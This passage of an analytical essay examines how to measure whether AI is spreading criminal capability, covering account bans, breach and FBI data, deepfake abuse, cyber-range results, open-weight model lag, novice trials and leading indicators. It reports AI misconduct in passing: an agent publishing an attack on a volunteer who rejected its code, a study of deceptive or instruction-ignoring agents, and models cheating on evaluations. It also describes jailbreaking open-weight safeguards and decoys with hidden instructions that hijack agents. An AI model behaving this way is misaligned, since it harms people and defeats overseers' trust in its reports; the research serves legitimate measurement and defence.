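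Sharing data has already helped readers, who learned from Verizon that nearly all the "medium or higher" accounts were medium. But Verizon did not publish the individual records, so outsiders still can't recalculate the trend.

AI companies could also copy the private matching of lists. Anthropic could send OpenAI scrambled versions of the email addresses and payment details behind its banned accounts, and OpenAI could report how many matched its own accounts and how many of those it had banned. This would reveal some users who had moved between companies. It would miss those who used new details for each account, and they are likely to be the most careful criminals.

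### Where the comparison with malware fails

A malicious file usually does the same thing wherever it is found, so companies can exchange copies and rescan old files with new detectors. Rotbrow is a partial exception, because the same program went from tolerated to malicious when researchers learned what some versions were doing, but Microsoft could still identify every susceptible copy. Misuse of an AI model often depends on who is asking and why, which a saved conversation may not show.

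Microsoft also checked much the same computers repeatedly. Its removal tool ran more than 600 million times a month in early 2014, and a computer stayed in use after the tool had cleaned it. Anthropic removes the accounts it counts, and their owners may return under other names or not at all. A falling infection rate is therefore evidence that fewer computers were infected, but the number of bans can fall without fewer people misusing Anthropic's models.

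AI misuse is also harder for outsiders to check, because usually only the company that provides a model sees a user's requests. A denial-of-service attack can leave traces at the victim, at the servers that reflect the traffic and on the networks in between, so several organizations can record it independently.

Most importantly, Microsoft counted victims' computers, while AI companies mostly count attackers' accounts. One account can produce no victims or thousands. If AI lets an existing gang attack ten times as many businesses, the number of malicious accounts may not change, even though the businesses would clearly see the damage.

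## Evidence from outside the AI companies

If AI is enabling more people to break into networks or defraud strangers, victims, police and security companies should notice too. These outsiders also make mistakes, but for different reasons than the AI companies do. A better classifier at Anthropic can raise the share of riskier accounts among those it bans, but it wouldn't increase the number of break-ins that hospitals report. If misuse figures and victims' reports rise together, better detection at Anthropic is a less likely explanation for the rise in misuse figures.

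Agreement between two sources is weaker evidence of a trend when one cause could affect both. Heavy news coverage of AI crime could lead Anthropic to hire more investigators, and also lead victims to mention AI when they report a fraud. Agreement also doesn't show that AI made people able to commit these crimes. More people may have turned to crime for other reasons and used Claude because many people do.

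Disagreement is harder to interpret. If misuse figures rise but reported harm does not, the AI company may have become better at catching people, attackers may be failing more often, or the harm may take months to come to light. An ability can also spread without anyone using it in the way experts feared. Raza (2026) points out in *The Deepfakes We Missed* that, despite many warnings, there is no documented case of a deepfake video deciding a national election in 2024.

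### Sources that share an origin

Verizon's breach report concludes that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale known techniques, but it bases this on Anthropic's data about banned accounts. Anthropic describes the arrangement as a partnership. Although Verizon gets its breach data from almost a hundred contributors, its report is not independent of the 832-account study on this point, and citing both means citing Anthropic's data twice.

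Repetition can also make a claim seem better supported than it is. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post saying that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* reported in a headline that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale, and attributed this to a "study". Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for the organization behind the database, recount this as a warning in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*.

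Secondary reports can misstate what a statistic measures. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software vulnerability, with or without AI. Its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), put that figure beside a claim that AI had cut the time attackers need from months to hours. Within days, the headlines of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) and Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* gave 31% as the share of breaches involving AI, which nobody had measured.

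### Self-driving cars as a test case

Incident databases don't rely on the AI companies' detectors, but they depend heavily on journalists. When recorded incidents rise, AI systems may have become more dangerous, people may be using them more, or the press may be paying more attention. Abraham and colleagues tried to separate these causes with three corrections. They estimated how many recent incidents had not yet reached the database, divided the incident counts by a measure of use, and removed the part of the series that varied with media attention. They then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", much as health agencies do with epidemics.

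Self-driving cars offered a way to check the results. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The AI Incident Database listed 75 incidents involving such cars between July 2014 and February 2025, mostly from news reports.

The two records barely agreed. The correlation between monthly incidents and monthly collisions was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match, and allowing for a two-month delay in reporting raised it only to 0.20. When Abraham and colleagues divided each record into phases separately, the phases matched in 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The news-based record also did not show three of the five turning points in the collision data.

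This comparison is somewhat unfair to the database. Its 75 incidents included crashes of Teslas under human supervision and a few incidents outside California, which the state's records don't cover. It also averaged only about 0.6 incidents a month, so chance had a large effect on the monthly counts. Even if the real accident rate varied from month to month with a standard deviation of half its average, and the database followed it perfectly apart from chance, the correlation would be only about 0.36. The weak match shows that the database was a poor guide to monthly changes, but it doesn't rule out that news reports could reveal a large, lasting change.

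From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents was flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues infer that incidents continued because there was more driving, not because driving became more dangerous. That is plausible, but the decline was uncertain enough that the rate may not have changed (*p* = 0.27).

They argue that people who know the industry have to interpret such data. By reading the news reports themselves, they identified three important events: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, the start of Cruise's service in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. The statistical model had no information about companies entering or leaving the market. However, they had already compared the database with the collision records, so this was not a blind test. They also acknowledge that the changes they identified were in how many cars were on the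 road, not in how safe each car was.

### Deepfakes without an official record

Deepfakes have no equivalent of California's collision reports or mileage, so Abraham and colleagues used substitutes when they analyzed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. To represent use, they counted the stars that people had given eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving each star's weight every two years. To represent media attention, they used Google searches for "deepfake".

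The raw number of incidents rose sharply in 2023. The corrected series instead moved to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months. This result held under different settings, including different rates of decline in the weight given to the stars.

The substitutes may still be poor measures. Someone can star a tool without using it, and many people make deepfakes on websites without visiting GitHub. Searches for "deepfake" also rise when deepfakes hurt people, so correcting for searches may remove some of the harm the researchers want to measure. Their explanation for the date of the shift is also doubtful, because the two face-swapping tools they link it to, Roop and FaceFusion, both came out in 2023.

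The label for those 43 months shows most clearly why a model is not enough. The six-phase rules classified the period as "endemic and mitigated", meaning that incidents continue but safeguards are containing them. Abraham and colleagues instead chose "endemic and unmitigated" because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk at a structural level. A government would respond very differently to the two labels, and the researchers chose between them using knowledge that was not in the incident data.

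### A fivefold rise in misbehaving AI

Another way to correct for attention is to compare the number of incidents with how much people are talking about the subject. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) did this for AI systems that deceive their users or ignore instructions. It studied AI misbehaving on its own, not people misusing it, so its results don't measure the number of criminals, but its method could be applied to misuse.

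Researchers collected 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI and included an image or a link to a chat. A language model filtered out the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420, and a stronger model scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. Posts that scored at least 5 described 698 separate incidents between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026. In one incident, a software project rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent published a blog post attacking the volunteer who had rejected it.

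| | First month | Last month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the filter | 31,159 | about 53,450 | 1.7 times |
| Posts reacting negatively to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

Incidents rose almost three times as fast as related posts, so a general increase in complaints about AI can't explain the whole rise. A change of detector can't explain it either, because the same model scored the posts from every month, an advantage this series has over most misuse figures.

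The comparison does not correct for growth in the use of AI agents. Only an AI system that can act on someone's files can delete them without permission, and such systems became much more popular in these months. OpenClaw, a free tool for running agents, came out in November 2025, and several stronger coding models followed. If people were using agents 4.9 times as much by the end of the period, incidents could have risen 4.9-fold without agents becoming more likely to misbehave. The number of related posts is not a reliable measure of agent use, because many of them concern ordinary chatbots.

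People's posting habits may have changed too. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted. If users began to attach fuller screenshots, many posts that would have scored 4 would now score 5, even if the AI systems behaved as before. A small shift near the cut-off could therefore have a large effect on the count, as it could with Anthropic's risk scores. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of wider use, changed reporting and a greater tendency to misbehave. They also acknowledge that data from X alone may overrepresent technology professionals.

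An equivalent study of misuse would have to compare the number of reported AI scams with the number of all reported scams and with the number of people using the tools.

### What breached companies can see

Verizon's own breach data, which are independent of Anthropic, give mixed evidence. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted methods of getting into a network in Anthropic's data. If AI were making phishing much more effective, one might expect phishing to account for a larger share of breaches, but its share stayed at 16%. Verizon suggests that AI may not be increasing the success rate against organizations. AI may still be helping criminals defraud individuals, whom Verizon's report doesn't cover. The number of successful phishing attacks could also have risen while their share stayed constant, if breaches of all kinds increased.

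The exploitation of software vulnerabilities fits the idea of diffusion better. It made up 32% of the AI-assisted methods, and its share of breaches rose from 20% to 31%. But companies had also fallen behind on repairs, so attackers would have found more unpatched flaws even without AI. The typical organization had 16 flaws to fix from the US government's list of those that attackers are known to exploit, up from 11 a year earlier, and the median time to fix one rose from 32 to 43 days. The timing also fits diffusion less well, because the data in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) run only from October 2024 to November 2025, and many of the most capable coding agents came later.

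Changes in how Verizon collects and classifies data make other comparisons unreliable. It analyzed more than 22,000 breaches, its highest number ever, but it had recruited more contributors and begun to collect data in bulk on large extortion campaigns. The share of breaches that began with stolen or guessed credentials fell from 22% to 13%, but it would have fallen only to 16% if Verizon had not added a category for pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to win someone's trust.

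The larger problem is that a victim sees what an attacker did but not how the attacker prepared. A script Claude wrote can leave the same traces as one a person wrote. Verizon asks whether an organization would notice that its attackers had used AI. Breach data can therefore help show whether attacks are becoming more common or more successful, but they can rarely show whether AI is the reason.

### Attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries"

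Some security companies nevertheless publish figures for attacks involving AI. CrowdStrike (2026) announced an 89% rise in "AI-enabled attacks". The page for CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) describes the same figure as an increase in "attacks by AI-enabled adversaries", which may be a very different thing, because "AI-enabled" there describes the attacker rather than the attack. ASIS International's *Attackers Increasingly Use AI To Target Trust, CrowdStrike Finds* then reported the figure as a rise in attacks in which the attackers had used AI.

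Suppose a gang carries out 100 attacks every year. In the second year, CrowdStrike learns that the gang used a chatbot to correct the spelling in one email. If CrowdStrike then labels the gang "AI-enabled", its count of attacks by such gangs could rise by 100 that year, even though the gang's attacks have hardly changed. CrowdStrike might have learned about the chatbot from a threat report by OpenAI or Anthropic, in which case its figure would partly reflect the AI companies' own detection.

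The figure could still reflect a real change, since groups that adopt AI may attack more often because it saves them time. CrowdStrike could test this by keeping its list of AI-using groups constant and comparing how often they attacked before and after adopting AI, with groups that never adopted it as a comparison. It could also publish the number of groups on the list each year. If that number had risen by 89% and attacks per group had not changed, the reported increase would mostly come from CrowdStrike labelling more groups as AI users.

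Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike's researchers think attackers use AI to improve existing methods, not to invent new ones. Verizon came to a similar view from Anthropic's data. If CrowdStrike based its opinion on its own investigations, this agreement is more useful evidence than the 89% figure.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives a 56% increase in AI-driven attacks, led by deepfake impersonations and malware that uses AI. The study covered 602 organizations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. An organization may well discover that a call in the boss's voice was a deepfake, because the boss can deny making it, but it is much less likely to discover who or what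 wrote a piece of malware. CrowdStrike and IBM both report increases, but security staff everywhere have also become quicker to suspect AI, which could raise both figures.

### Complaints to the FBI

The *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), an annual summary of complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, is the first to include a section on AI. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 (2.2%) were related to AI. Those complaints accounted for more than $893 million of the $20.9 billion in total losses (4.3%).

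The FBI told *The Register*, in a comment that Shadow AI Watch quotes, that it identifies these complaints from victims' statements and the keywords in them. It added that the true number could be higher, and SecureWorld's *FBI* calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". Many victims never learn that a voice or a message came from a machine, but relying on keywords can also make the total too high. Investment scams account for $632 million of it, and fraudsters often promise large profits from an "AI trading bot". A victim of such a scam would mention AI even if the bot never existed and a person wrote every message.

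There is little basis yet for inferring a trend. The FBI did not track the AI label for victims aged 60 and over in 2024, so it has no earlier figure to compare with the one for 2025. Raza reports that complaints mentioning synthetic media have grown more than tenfold over several years. But the word "deepfake" has become much more familiar, so a victim today is more likely to use it than a victim of the same fraud in 2020.

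Total losses rose by 26% in 2025, or about $4.3 billion. Under the FBI's label, AI-related losses would account for only about a fifth of that rise, even if they had been zero the year before. AI could explain most of the rise only if it was also involved in many frauds whose victims didn't notice or mention it.

### Email from before ChatGPT

Malicious emails provide better evidence of AI use than victims' suspicions do, because researchers can examine the text itself. According to the security company DomainTools, Verizon's 2025 report found that the use of AI-generated text in malicious emails had doubled in two years. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the detector misclassifies human writing as AI-generated.

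Researchers can estimate a detector's false positive rate by running it on spam sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This spam is a large sample of real criminal writing, and people wrote nearly all of it. If a detector flags 4% of the spam from early 2022, its false positive rate is about 4%.

As with flagged accounts, subtracting the false positives can make a rise proportionally larger. If the detector flags 5% of spam in one year and 10% two years later, and 4% is false positives, the remainder has grown sixfold, although the flagged share has only doubled. If the detector had flagged 4% in every year, including those before ChatGPT, there would be no sign of AI-written spam.

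*Do Spammers Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2025), by researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda, applies this approach to malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. By the end of that period, AI had written about 51% of the spam, but only about 14% of the business email compromise messages, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to get a payment.

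This is some of the strongest evidence that criminals have adopted AI. The detector worked on text from any source, so the result includes people who used open-weight models, whom no AI company could have observed. A change in Anthropic's or OpenAI's enforcement could not have produced this result.

The baseline becomes less reliable with time. If people pick up phrases from chatbots, a detector will start to flag more human writing, and the old false positive rate will be too low. Newer models may also write in ways that the detector misses. Barracuda could examine only the emails it had recognized as malicious, so if AI-written messages are better at avoiding its filters, the true share is higher than 51%.

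Adoption is also different from diffusion. Spammers could write spam before ChatGPT, and many now probably use AI because it is quicker or produces better English. That would explain why AI is so common in bulk email and much rarer in carefully targeted fraud, and would be consistent with Verizon's finding that phishing's share of breaches has hardly moved. To show diffusion, researchers would need evidence that people are now sending convincing messages they could not have written before, for example in languages they don't speak.

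### Abuse images made by schoolchildren

The clearest outside evidence that AI has given unskilled people a new ability concerns sexual images. Raza cites the Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline, which found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Its analysts examine the videos directly. They may have searched harder or become better at recognizing AI, but even if they had become ten times as likely to find each video, the number of videos would still have grown 26-fold. The number of people responsible may have grown much less, since one person can make hundreds of videos.

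A case in South Korea shows more about who those people are. In August 2024, it emerged that students and others had been circulating sexual deepfakes of people they knew, with thousands of victims at more than 500 schools. More than 80% of the suspects police identified were minors. Teenagers may be easier to catch than adults, so minors' share of all offenders may be lower. But very few teenagers could have made realistic fakes with ordinary editing software, so AI almost certainly gave many of them an ability they had lacked.

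The same may not have happened with hacking. Breaking into a company takes many steps, any of which can fail, whereas a face-swapping app makes a finished fake from a single photograph.

### What criminals tell one another

Criminal forums could show whether unskilled hackers are benefiting in the same way. Members describe their problems to each other, and their posts from before ChatGPT give some idea of how skilled they were without it. But forums are biased, because people who sell "dark" chatbots exaggerate what the products can do, and the most capable criminals may avoid public discussion. Anthropic's investigators also read hacker forums, so a case they found through a forum post would not independently confirm that post.

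*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of posts in the cybercrime underground, offers little evidence that AI was turning novices into experts. The people who benefited from AI coding tools were mostly already skilled and used them for routine programming. Unskilled members got little out of the tools and did better with ready-made scripts. Beginners also seemed to value the company of other hackers as much as technical instruction, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for that company. AI had come into some use in simple fraud and in schemes that earn a little money from each of a very large number of people, but there was little sign of wider disruption.

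This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's September 2026 report of individuals running campaigns that would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. Those individuals may have been rare exceptions, since Anthropic picked its most notable cases. Or the situation may have changed, because the forum study came out earlier in the year and agents improved quickly. Repeating the study would help show which explanation is right. If novices can now run such campaigns, forum members who used to recommend ready-made scripts to beginners should have started recommending agents instead.

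## Leading indicators that depend less on detection

Forum posts, breach reports and complaints to the police mostly record what criminals have already done. A leading indicator is a measure that tends to move before the harm that people use it to predict. A good one could warn that hacking ability was about to reach more people, without relying on Anthropic or OpenAI to catch them first. Four tests help to judge a candidate:

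1. Fixed method. Whoever compiles the indicator measures the same thing in the same way each time, or runs the old and new methods in parallel when something has to change.
2. Independence. The indicator doesn't move when an AI company changes its classifiers, bans or staffing.
3. Link to harm. More people have suffered harm after the indicator rose in the past, and there is a reason to expect this to continue.
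4. Checked lead time. Someone has compared the indicator with later harm and measured the delay between them.

Lead times are easy to get wrong because testing many possible delays makes a chance match more likely. Suppose an analyst compares an indicator with harm at each delay from one to 12 months, and each comparison has a 5% chance of producing a false match. If the comparisons were independent, the analyst would find at least one false match 46% of the time. The analyst therefore needs to check the chosen lead time on separate data.

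A company could randomly sample its own traffic using the same method each period, but the sample would miss people who use another company's model or an open-weight one. The candidate indicators below can cover those people too.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures what models can do without waiting for anyone to misuse them. Some of its tests use cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to attack on its own. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. AISI reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's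 GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra 11 times out of 11, at $429. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

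OpenAI can monitor and ban the users of these models, so the results show only what may spread later. Scores for models that anyone can download are more relevant to diffusion. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, one such model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, averaged step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

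One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so Kimi K3 could be as reliable as GPT-5.5 or much less so. Open-weight models seem to have struggled most with long attacks. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of a set of multi-step scenarios. It often finished the reconnaissance or broke in at an early stage, but then failed to complete the attack.

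These tests come fairly close to a fixed method, because AISI can give every model the same network and the same budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. When AISI compared open and closed models on short tasks, it used 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could include older results. But AISI has found that raising the token budget changes how capable models look and how fast the best ones seem to be improving. A gap measured at 2.5 million tokens per attempt may not apply to a gang willing to pay for more.

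Cheating can also distort the scores. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Irregular's tests of Z.ai's next model, which carried out some multistage attacks but broke its instructions in separate evaluations. Some shortcuts would help a real attacker too, but finding a test's answers does not help anyone attack a real network.

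Trends in the scores are less stable than the scores themselves. AISI estimates the length of the cyber tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 that it doubled every 4.7 months. The first estimate implies a 2.8-fold increase in a year, and the second a 5.9-fold increase. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than the projections.

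### How far behind open-weight models are

If open-weight models trail closed ones by a steady lag, today's closed models indicate what anyone will be able to download in a few months. AISI measures this lag by comparing the release dates of models with similar results. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. On the ranges, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

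In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a similar estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry and a colleague. The estimate uses an index that combines several cyber benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores: 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4 (released in March), 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview (both released in April), and 171 for the newest closed models. They advise caution because some scores rest on only a few tests.

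Epoch AI seems to count the six to seven months back from October, when it published the estimate, but GLM-5.3 came out in August. A gap counted back from the present grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. GLM-5.3 came out about five months after GPT-5.4, which it slightly outscored, so the two organizations agree more closely than their headline figures suggest.

Expressing the gap in months can also hide how much open-weight models still have to improve. The best closed models gained eight points on this index between March and April 2026, so eight points count as one month. GLM-5.3 was five points below Mythos Preview, and open-weight models could take much longer than a month to gain those five points if they improve more gradually.

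The size of the gap between models also depends on the test. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws. That was higher than the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But GLM-5.3 trailed both on ExploitBench, which requires models to develop working attacks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

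A model's general ability does not reliably indicate its cyber ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap in general ability of four months since January 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind on December 3. But Moonshot says it deliberately reduced its model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), so the best open-weight model overall may not be the best at hacking.

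### Predicting when open-weight models catch up

Mythos Preview's success in April 2026 allows a check on these estimates. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, one should have matched it between August and November 2026. If they are six to ten months behind, as AISI found for most of 2025, one should match it between October 2026 and February 2027. Whether an open-weight model has done so yet depends on what counts as a match.

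| What counts as matching Mythos Preview | Result |
|---|---|
| Completing The Last Ones at least once | Kimi K3 did so in July 2026, after about three months |
| Building complete exploits without help | GLM-5.3 could do so when it came out in August, after about four months |
| Completing The Last Ones in six of ten attempts | Kimi K3 managed one in ten in July |
| Scoring 165 on Epoch AI's index | GLM-5.3 had 160 in October |

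The result for building exploits comes from Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes both models as strong at building exploits, but not as equally good.

Open-weight models caught up sooner than either range predicted under the loosest definition of catching up, but they had not done so by the time of these tests under the strictest. A forecast that open-weight models would "match Mythos by November", without defining "match", could therefore be judged either right or wrong.

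A prediction about Zero Energy can still be tested. AISI was publishing results on GPT-6 Astra by the end of September 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months from then, one would match GPT-6 Astra between late January and late April 2027. A ten-month lag would extend this to late July. Anyone could check this version of the prediction: "By July 31, 2027, an open-weight model will complete Zero Energy at least once in ten attempts, with the same starting access and token budget as GPT-6 Astra."

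This prediction assumes that open-weight developers can repeat the latest jump in ability. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether they will repeat even the April 2026 jump. The prediction also assumes that they will keep publishing their best models with hacking ability intact. Moonshot has already chosen to limit that ability, and Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. The US government may also restrict open-weight models. Finally, AISI has to test the model, because if it waits three months or never runs the test, the prediction could come true without anyone knowing.

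### From capability to crime

Even a correct prediction would cover only what a model can do. The Last Ones begins after the attacker has entered the network, and neither range has security staff trying to stop the attack. Criminals also have to find victims who will pay and then move the money. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, but that agents running on criminals' own machines could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. If so, a model that is moderately good at everything could cause more crime than one that is very good only at finding flaws.

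Cost and safeguards are unlikely to hold criminals back for long. AISI estimates that one full attempt at The Last Ones costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of open-weight models.

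Capability tests are most useful for showing when an obstacle disappears. If no downloadable model could complete an attack in July and several can in December, unskilled people have gained a way to attempt it, though the tests can't show how many will.

### Trials with novices

A trial can measure diffusion more directly. Researchers recruit people without the relevant skill, randomly give half of them access to AI, and ask everyone to do the same tasks.

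Biologists have run such a trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked on five tasks in a real laboratory, in four-hour sessions. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled the process of building a virus from genetic material. Access to AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks.

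That doesn't rule out a large effect. Suppose 5% of the internet group would have completed the core tasks (an invented figure). With about 76 people in each group, AI would have to raise that share to 20% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To have the same chance of detecting a rise to 10%, the researchers would need about 435 people in each group.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a large effect on work done at a computer. Novices with AI got over 17% of the answers right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The ratio of those percentages is about 3.4. The paper describes the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778.

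Together, the two studies suggest that AI helps novices more with answering questions and writing code than with physical work. Hacking is done on a computer, so the second study may be more relevant to it. But its participants took benchmark tests, while an attack on a company involves dozens of steps, any of which can fail.

For hacking, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a novice through capture-the-flag competitions, in which people practice breaking into systems set up for the purpose. The novice used an AI agent connected to ordinary security tools, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had attempted a national competition. They found signs that AI sped up the novice's progress, but without a randomized trial they couldn't tell how far the same person would have got without AI.

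A trial designed as a leading indicator would give novices a model that criminals can obtain and ask them to carry out a full attack on a cyber range such as The Last Ones. It would compare their results with those of novices who had only the internet and ready-made hacking tools. Researchers could repeat the trial every six months with new recruits and the latest open-weight model. Measuring whether the benefit from using a model had grown between two trials would take about twice as many people per trial as measuring the benefit in one, because both results would be uncertain.

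Such a trial would not depend on AI companies' enforcement, and its method could stay fixed. Its weakness is that the results may not reflect real-world harm, because paid volunteers in a laboratory have no fear of prison and may give up more easily than someone who expects to make thousands of dollars.

### Signs that criminals have adopted agents

If novices benefit from AI agents, criminals should start to use them more. Cybersecurity AI, the public framework that the novice in the capture-the-flag study used, connects language models to standard tools for testing a network's defenses. Downloads of such frameworks are easy to count and could reflect growing criminal use, but students and security professionals download them too. It would be more useful to count the attacks in which investigators found traces of a particular framework.

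In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents, which anyone can run, being used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This shows that attackers can use such agents against real targets, but one case isn't enough to establish a trend.

Prices in criminal markets could show a trend sooner. Criminals called access brokers break into companies and sell the access to others. If AI made break-ins easier, brokers should have more to sell, and the price should fall. But the price would also fall if police arrested the buyers. A lower price with more sales suggests that supply has grown, while fewer sales would suggest that demand has shrunk. However, most observers can see only the asking price, and some of the listings are fake.

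Subscription prices for criminal chatbots are harder to interpret. More demand for AI should push them up, but criminals who can download GLM-5.3 for free have little reason to pay for a worse product. So prices could collapse even when criminals are adopting AI fastest.

Researchers can look for AI agents directly with honeypots, the decoy machines they used to count denial-of-service attacks. A decoy can include hidden text with an instruction to run an unusual command. A person would probably be suspicious and a simple script would not understand it, but an AI agent might obey. Timing can also help tell them apart. A script sends a fixed series of commands almost instantly, a person may take a minute to think, and an agent can adapt to what it finds within seconds.

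Decoys with hidden instructions can detect AI agents without help from the AI companies, including agents that run on open-weight models. But newer agents may learn to ignore the instructions, so the decoys would find fewer agents even as attackers used more of them. Researchers could reduce this problem by leaving some decoys unchanged for years and running new designs beside them. Security companies also scan the internet with agents, so someone would have to separate theirs from the criminals'. Decoys also attract people who search the internet for any weak machine rather than those who have picked a victim.

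### How quickly attackers exploit new flaws

Another indicator is how quickly attackers exploit newly disclosed software flaws. When a company discloses a flaw, its customers need time to install the fix, and attackers try to use the flaw before customers install it. The time to exploitation runs from the date of disclosure to the date of the first known attack. If AI can turn a description of a flaw into a working attack, this time should shrink.

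In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman, Barry and their colleagues (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use published fixes for the Firefox browser to build attacks. Mozilla publishes the code of these fixes before it sends them to users. The researchers gave the model only information that was public when each version came out, and up to 48 hours to find an attack. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. The attacks would have stolen a file from the computer of anyone who visited a web page the model had built.

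Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Preparing the experiment cost over $100,000, which would deter many novices, although someone could share the finished setup. A similar sum spent attacking Google's Chrome browser produced no success. GLM-5.3 also needed a second, unpublished flaw to attack the latest Firefox versions. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27.

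The experiment shows why the starting date matters. An attacker could use a published fix to exploit Firefox before the official announcement. The time to exploitation, measured from that announcement, would then be negative, which would suggest that the attacker had secret knowledge of the flaw even though they had learned of it from public code.

A large negative number can also dominate an average. Say attackers exploited four flaws two, three, five and ten days after disclosure, and a fifth 200 days before disclosure. The average is −36 days, but the median is three. Analysts who leave out flaws exploited before disclosure would report an average of five days.

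Recent flaws cause a further problem, because slow attacks on them haven't happened yet. Suppose attackers always exploit a third of flaws five days after disclosure, a third after 50 days and a third after 300. The true average is 118 days. If companies disclose flaws evenly through the year and an analyst calculates the average on December 31, nearly all the five-day attacks will have happened but only 18% of the 300-day ones, and the calculated average will be 50 days. So attacks will seem faster in the latest year than in earlier years, which the analyst has had longer to observe.

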